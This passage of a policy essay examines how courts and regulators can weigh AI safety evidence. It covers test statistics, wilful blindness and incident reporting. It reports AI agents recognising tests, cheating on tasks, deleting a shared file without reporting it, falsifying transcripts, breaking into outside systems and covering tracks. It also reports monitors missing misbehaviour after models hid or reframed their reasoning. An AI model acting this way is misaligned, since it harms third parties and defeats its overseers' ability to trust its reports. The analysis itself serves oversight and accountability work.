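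These changes weaken the case for a law that requires a full explanation, since two of the leading teams no longer make one their main goal. Interpretability may still be useful, and Lindsey thinks it is becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

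After an accident, investigators may have no access to evidence from inside the model. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts written by OpenAI's agents when they examined how those agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR could not run the main model involved, and it found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A law could require developers to preserve a model after a serious incident and give investigators access to it. This would be useful even if the tools for examining the model were still immature.

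### What a clean test record proves

Tests of behaviour are easier to put into numbers. If Alder's model completed 3,000 independent trials without giving a dangerous dose, Alder could say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.999^3,000) of completing all the trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level, after *n* trials without a failure, is 3 divided by *n*.

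A failure rate of up to one in 1,000 would allow up to 1,000 dangerous doses a day if the model is used a million times daily. Alder would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the model fails less than once a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If Alder wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, and all the versions of a question tended to succeed or fail together, it would learn little more than it would from 30 trials, and the limit would be about 1 in 10.

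The result also depends on how reliably the grader catches failures. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous doses, a clean record shows only that the rate of noticed failures is below 1 in 1,000, and the real rate could be close to 2 in 1,000.

Above all, the trials must resemble real use, and evaluation coverage measures how well they do. The dosing flaw appears only in long conversations. Suppose these make up 1 per cent of use, so that a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are clean, the failure rate in long conversations could still be nearly 1 in 10. With 10,000 long conversations a day, almost 1,000 patients a day could get a dangerous dose. If Alder instead tested 3,000 long conversations and found no failures, that would limit the number to about ten a day. Targeted testing like this is far more informative than a larger random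 sample, but Alder can do it only if someone suspects the weakness.

This arithmetic does not cover an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a competition in which people made 5.7 million attempts in November 2026 to bypass models' safeguards, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. Against the most resistant model, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them against that model would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

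### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. If it recognises some tests and behaves better in them, those results don't show how it would behave in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials would then be evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The developer usually doesn't know what share of its tests the model recognised, so it cannot simply correct the figure.

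A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found, so searching its written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" will miss some cases. Interpretability evidence can contribute most to a legal test here, because it bears on whether the behavioural results can be trusted. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reran its tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the study influenced his thinking.

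Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to check a random sample of real conversations after release, with protections for users' privacy. But unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote deliberately, a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so a court could not treat the behaviour as proof of fraud.

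Whether a model can recognize a test matters less for the dosing flaw, where the model loses track of a fact, than for dangers such as deception. A clean test record is therefore weakest as evidence against some of the most serious dangers.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The models searched the internet for solutions, for example, or attacked systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 per cent. AISI used another AI model to monitor the records for cheating, and checked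 this monitor against examples that people had identified. It describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes agents that solved a task with information they would not have in the real setting the test was meant to imitate. A regulator who saw only the scores could not tell whether the model would have succeeded in that setting.

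### What the Gray Swan results reveal and omit

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its public tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

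| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful evidence. The developer of a model that cheats in half its runs could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and a hospital choosing an agent would want to see the table. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train their models on the answers.

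Small differences are less informative. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so these results could not show whether the model complied with a law that allowed agents to cheat in at most 5 per cent of runs.

The ranking also depends on which danger is measured, so a single safety score would hide differences between models. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions that attackers plant in the material an agent reads, but that they cheated more than the leading models did.

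An average can also hide a situation in which a model nearly always misbehaves. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told an OpenAI model from the Astra series that a chess match would measure "your ability", and the model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined ability as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five attempts, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 45 per cent. The experiment shows that a measured rate can depend on how the tester words the rules, so a developer could argue in court that its model had merely read an ambiguous instruction differently.

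A cheating rate is also a poor measure of how much harm would follow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that a more capable model could do more damage without cheating any more often. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument in its title, which is reasonable as a warning. But good behavior on a low-stakes task, such as tidying files, does not show that a model would behave well with control of a power grid.

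Reports from users cover some of what the tests leave out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classes 121 of them as severe. Only 6 per cent concern the kind of cheating Gray Swan measures, while 43 per cent concern agents that did more than they were asked to. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a model classified them. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well. A regulator could use them to decide what to test next, but not whether a model passes.

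### Tests and explanations made to pass

Once a measure has legal consequences, developers have a reason to improve their score rather than the model. A dishonest developer could do this by repeating a test until it passes. Suppose Birch's model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, so a batch of 3,000 test conversations has only a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. If Birch runs 20 batches, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it could publish only that one. An honest developer could get nearly the same result by blaming each bad batch on a faulty test and running it again.

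Developers can also choose easy tests, or train a model on questions like those in the test until it passes them without improving elsewhere. Regulators could limit this by making a developer register its plan before testing and report every run, and by keeping some questions secret. But outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are any good.

Misleading explanations are even easier to produce. A developer could trace how its model reached a hundred answers, publish the ten traces that make sense and call them typical. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that used race to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, but ignored race on the artificial cases that two popular explanation methods generate, so the explanations hid its role. Those methods are simpler than the ones frontier laboratories use, but a law that accepted any plausible explanation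 would encourage the same trick.

If the law rewards developers when a monitor of their model's internals finds no problems, it could also make the monitor less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a version of this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that trained its model until an internal monitor stopped raising alarms might get the same result. Regulators should therefore find out whether the developer used a monitor in training before they accept a lack of alarms as evidence of good behaviour.

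### Who should do the checking

A developer knows its model best but wants to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent because Claude is the company's own model. Outside companies have commercial ties too. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

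There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are hired affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a two-year trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

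An AI regulator could copy most of that design by charging developers a fee, assigning evaluators itself and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating interpretability work would be harder because the second team would need access to the model's internals, though it could work on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the weights. Regulators would also have trouble finding independent experts, as injured people would in the negligence cases that Ramakrishnan discusses. Evaluators also lack a settled method like the one chemists use to measure smoke, so two of them could disagree about whether an agent had cheated.

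### Evidence that could support a duty now

Current methods are much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. A single confirmed case proves that a model can recommend a dangerous dose, but thousands of trials without one show only that it probably does so rarely. It is therefore safer for the law to impose duties when a developer finds a danger than to grant permissions when the developer finds none.

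Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to weak security and two tendencies of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already found both tendencies in testing and described them in earlier publications, but its tests had not predicted when they would matter. A legal duty to contain models with known tendencies of this kind would not have required anyone to explain the tendencies.

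Legislators could also require developers to test for named dangers and to report the results in a form that others can judge. The report would need to cover:

- how the developer chose its test cases, and how they compare with real use;
- every run of the planned tests on the version it released;
- how often its grading method misses a failure; and
- how it looked for signs that the model recognised the tests, and what it found.

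A numerical limit can work where failures are common enough to count and people agree on what a failure is. Dangerous doses meet both conditions. The limit should apply to the top of the confidence interval, because a developer with too few trials would then have to run more. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 for long conversations, Alder would need at least 3,000 of them without a failure, and Birch, with no trials, could not pass. No such limit can work for an epidemic, since nobody can run the trials. A legal duty in that case would have to depend on whether skilled testers can get dangerous help from the model, and on what the developer does if they can.

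Interpretability evidence can support narrow claims, such as Alder's claim that its fix makes the model still take the kidney disease into account late in a conversation, if an outside expert has repeated the intervention. A developer could also have a duty to investigate when an internal monitor raises an alarm. The lack of an alarm should count very little in the developer's favor for now, given what Lindsey says about the monitors' reliability.

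No current method can prove that a developer understands a frontier model as a whole. If a statute required developers to prove this, regulators would have to either refuse every frontier model or accept explanations that nobody could check.

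## Whether courts and regulators can detect chosen ignorance

A developer may fail to understand its model because the tools are immature or because it chose not to find out. Under a rule that covers only known dangers, to win, Birch's patient must prove that Birch's ignorance was deliberate.

### The copied deep fryer

In the leading American case on wilful blindness, SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool to the touch. Sunbeam, an American company, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which had no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him what it had copied. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe.

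To win, SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew about the infringement. In the Supreme Court of the United States' *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness would do. It has two parts:

- the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The justices thought this standard too loose, because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because someone can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth. They still upheld the verdict. Pentalpha's president held US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a denial.

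### Why skipping a test may not be enough

Birch's patient would struggle with both parts. In the earlier example, Birch's model had a 20 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and under strict liability the test was worth its cost at anything above 5 per cent. Twenty per cent is hardly a high probability, so Birch could skip a test that was worth running and still not be wilfully blind. The gap between the probability that justifies testing and the probability that wilful blindness requires is wider for catastrophes, where a chance of one in 1,000 would justify a great deal of testing.

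Birch itself must also have held the belief, and the belief must concern the relevant fact. Every developer knows that its model has some flaws, so the patient would need evidence that somebody at Birch thought this kind of flaw was likely.

The Supreme Court's test also requires deliberate action. Pentalpha hid something from its lawyer, whereas Birch did nothing. The patient could point to older appeals court decisions that the Supreme Court cited as broadly consistent with its test. In one of them, ignorance was deliberate if the defendant had seen facts that made a crime particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". A manager who refused an engineer's request to test long conversations might be wilfully blind under that wording. Birch could reply that the Supreme Court's own wording requires an active effort to avoid the facts, and that a refusal is not one.

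Other conduct would be easier to classify as chosen ignorance. Birch might cancel a test halfway through because the early results looked bad, or tell staff to stop recording a certain kind of failure. It might hire an outside evaluator but withhold the complaints that had worried it, almost exactly as Pentalpha did.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. He also thought that blame might depend on why the person stayed blind. An AI developer that declines to read its users' medical conversations, for example, may be protecting their privacy. Kennedy also wrote that jurors can often infer actual knowledge from attempts to avoid evidence, so the doctrine may be less necessary than it seems.

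Proof of chosen ignorance comes from signs that someone suspected a problem, such as an email or an instruction that makes no sense unless somebody feared what an investigation would find. A company that has never investigated its model, and whose staff have never discussed doing so, leaves few such signs.

### What a company knows

Suppose a support worker at Birch reads a complaint from a kidney patient. An engineer knows that the model sometimes loses early details in long conversations, and a manager knows that nobody has tested for this. Together they have nearly all the information needed to identify the dosing flaw, but none of them has combined it.

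In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals that large but didn't. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

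Critics object that this can create a guilty mind that no person had. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to accept collective knowledge as proof of scienter under the False Claims Act, because a company could then owe triple damages for a loose form of constructive knowledge. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that the bank case was about wilful blindness and that lawyers had misread it.

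The critics have the better argument where the law requires suspicion, because a suspicion forms only when someone connects the facts. Adding up what three employees knew can show that Birch should have found the flaw, which is enough for negligence, but not that anyone suspected it.

In Australia, the law professor Elise Bant argues that courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, meaning its policies and routine practices, without searching for a guilty employee. A court would examine what a system predictably does and whether the company chose to keep it. Under a related rule in Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

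The High Court of Australia came close to this reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A private college used paid agents to recruit students, who took out government loans for their fees. The college used to phone applicants to check that they wanted the course, and it withdrew students who had never taken part before they owed any money. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, knowing that agents might sign people up improperly. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and some judges discussed Bant's approach.

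Under such a rule, the patient could rely on how Birch had organised itself and would not need an incriminating email. If Birch deleted conversations after a week and sent complaints to a team that could not read them, its ignorance would be the predictable result of its own design.

Courts and regulators would have difficulty telling deliberate ignorance from a mistake. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors chatted with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages. From outside, a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have looked much the same. A court would need evidence that somebody understood what the setting did and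 left it on, and nothing in the article suggests this.

### Break-ins that sat in the logs

The break-ins by Anthropic's models raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the company began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had found the break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for months.

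In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as severe.

On these facts, Anthropic would probably not count as wilfully blind. It told its models they had no internet access, and neither it nor the partner that built the tests knew this was wrong. Leaving transcripts unread is also not an active step to avoid learning what they contain. A negligence claim would be stronger, because Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

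The analysis would change if somebody had warned the company, because a warning would bear directly on the first part of the *Global-Tech* test. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, listed whether anyone had given such a warning among the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. The office also asked which models and which period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now say that there were no other incidents.

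Other developers now have warnings that Anthropic lacked in June. They have read that agents from two leading companies escaped from tests, and Anthropic has urged them to search their own records. A developer that has run similar tests and still declines to look would find it harder to claim that it suspected nothing.

### The complaint of 12 November

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November, as Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announced. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover this. It also alleges that the five companies do not fully understand their systems, know that they do not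 consistently act as intended, and have no reliable way to control them.

If the groups prove the delay, it would be better evidence that OpenAI was careless than that it chose ignorance. The delay alone would not show chosen ignorance, because a few days might reflect weak monitoring or a well-hidden attack. *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that investigators found the agents often tried to cover their tracks.

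The allegation about understanding is more unusual, because it is that the companies knew they did not understand their models. That could help show that releasing the models was unreasonable. It would help less under *Global-Tech*, because a company can know that its system is unpredictable without believing that a particular break-in has probably happened.

The groups may not need to prove either kind of knowledge. They want an injunction, and California's unfair competition law does not generally require proof of intent. But if they rely on a breach of another statute, such as an anti-hacking law, they would have to prove whatever state of mind that statute requires.

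### A duty to report what nobody has read

In October, the White House task force ordered companies to report and remedy incidents such as the visa applications. Aydogan reports that the task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from the task force's leaders that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, and one of them, the defence official Emil Michael, still had to build the reporting system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

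Whether a company reports an incident late depends on whether time is counted from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the break-ins but around three months after the first of them. If time is counted from discovery, it acted promptly. California's Senate Bill 53 also counts from discovery, giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A company that never reads its logs never discovers anything, so it can comply however many networks its agents break into, while a company that reads them gains a duty to report and probably some bad publicity. The White House's later proposal to protect companies that report would reduce that disadvantage, but it would not require companies to read their logs.

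American health-privacy rules have a better way of deciding when a reporting deadline starts. A hospital must notify patients of a data breach within 60 days of discovering it, and the rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent, other than the culprit, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. This also avoids most disputes about collective knowledge, because one employee's knowledge is enough. A similar rule for AI would start the deadline running in April if a diligent developer would have read the transcripts then.

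Someone still has to discover the incident. Bank regulators deal with this by requiring banks to maintain a programme for detecting money laundering. An inadequate programme is a violation regardless of what it missed. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to offences that included failing to maintain such a programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, and they did not have to prove what the bank knew about each transfer.

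### What each remedy would catch

Legislators have several ways to make ignorance harder to choose or easier to prove.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required logging and review | Incidents that left a trace in the developer's own systems | Activity on other people's computers, and traces that reviewers misread |
| Minimum tests | A developer that did not look for a listed danger | Dangers that are not on the list |
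| Outside evaluators | Problems that staff overlooked or preferred to leave alone | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Whistleblower protection | Cancelled tests and rejected warnings | Dangers that nobody inside has noticed |
| Adverse inferences from missing records | Gaps in the evidence, once somebody sues | Harm that no victim traces to the developer |

Logging is the first remedy because the others work better with a record to examine. Anthropic could check the contractors' conversations afterwards only because the raw transcripts had survived. A model searched them and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse, according to The Next Web.

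The records must also last long enough to be checked. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after six months, the record of the January break-in would have been gone by the time it looked in August.

No staff could read 481 million transcripts, so other models have to do most of the reviewing, and they can be misled. When Anthropic tested its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness on the old incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they wrote that the models had believed the targets were part of the exercise, and in September they withdrew that claim as too strong. A law requiring review would therefore have to cover what agents did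 as well as what they wrote. Anthropic now monitors most other internal use of its frontier agents, and a legislature could require every large developer to do the same.

Minimum tests would help with the weakest point in the wilful blindness doctrine, which is the need to prove why a developer didn't test. If the law required Birch to test long conversations, skipping the test would be a breach whatever the reason. A regulator could detect the breach from the missing result, though it would still have to judge whether the tests that developers did run were any good. But lists of required tests tend to be updated only after accidents. Before 2026 Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and a regulator's list would probably have had the same gap. Anthropic added such an exercise after the break-ins.

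An outside evaluation can lead a developer to find problems even before the evaluation starts. Anthropic discovered the January break-in because it was preparing files for METR. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. But all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that an outside partner had built, and the partner had not noticed the open connection either.

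What an outside evaluator can detect depends heavily on its access. METR had only some of OpenAI's data when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. A developer could still do what Pentalpha did and leave out the one fact that an evaluator needs. A statute could require developers to disclose known complaints and internal warnings to the evaluator, and penalize omissions.

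Employees are the most likely source of evidence about that kind of omission. They know who asked for a test and who refused it, and both parts of *Global-Tech* require that evidence. Senate Bill 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Contractors and outsiders need a channel too. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Whistleblowers can also expose incidents that a company knows about and keeps quiet. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had until then chosen not to disclose. But no employee could have reported Anthropic's January break-in before August if nobody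 there knew about it.

At trial, a judge can allow an adverse inference by telling jurors that they may assume missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. For electronic records, federal courts allow this only if the party had a duty to preserve them because a lawsuit was under way or expected, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of them. Birch could avoid an adverse inference by never recording the conversations.

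Employment law has a stronger version. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer that had not kept adequate records of their hours, though the law required it to. The Supreme Court held that the workers could prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer then had to disprove them. If the law required Birch to keep its medical conversations for a year and it had none, a patient's screenshot and hospital records could be enough to shift the burden in the same way. This would also hurt an honest start-up that lost its data through incompetence, although reliable storage is fairly cheap.

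All of this depends on a victim suing. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed anything, so they would have had no reason to ask for a log if Anthropic had not searched.
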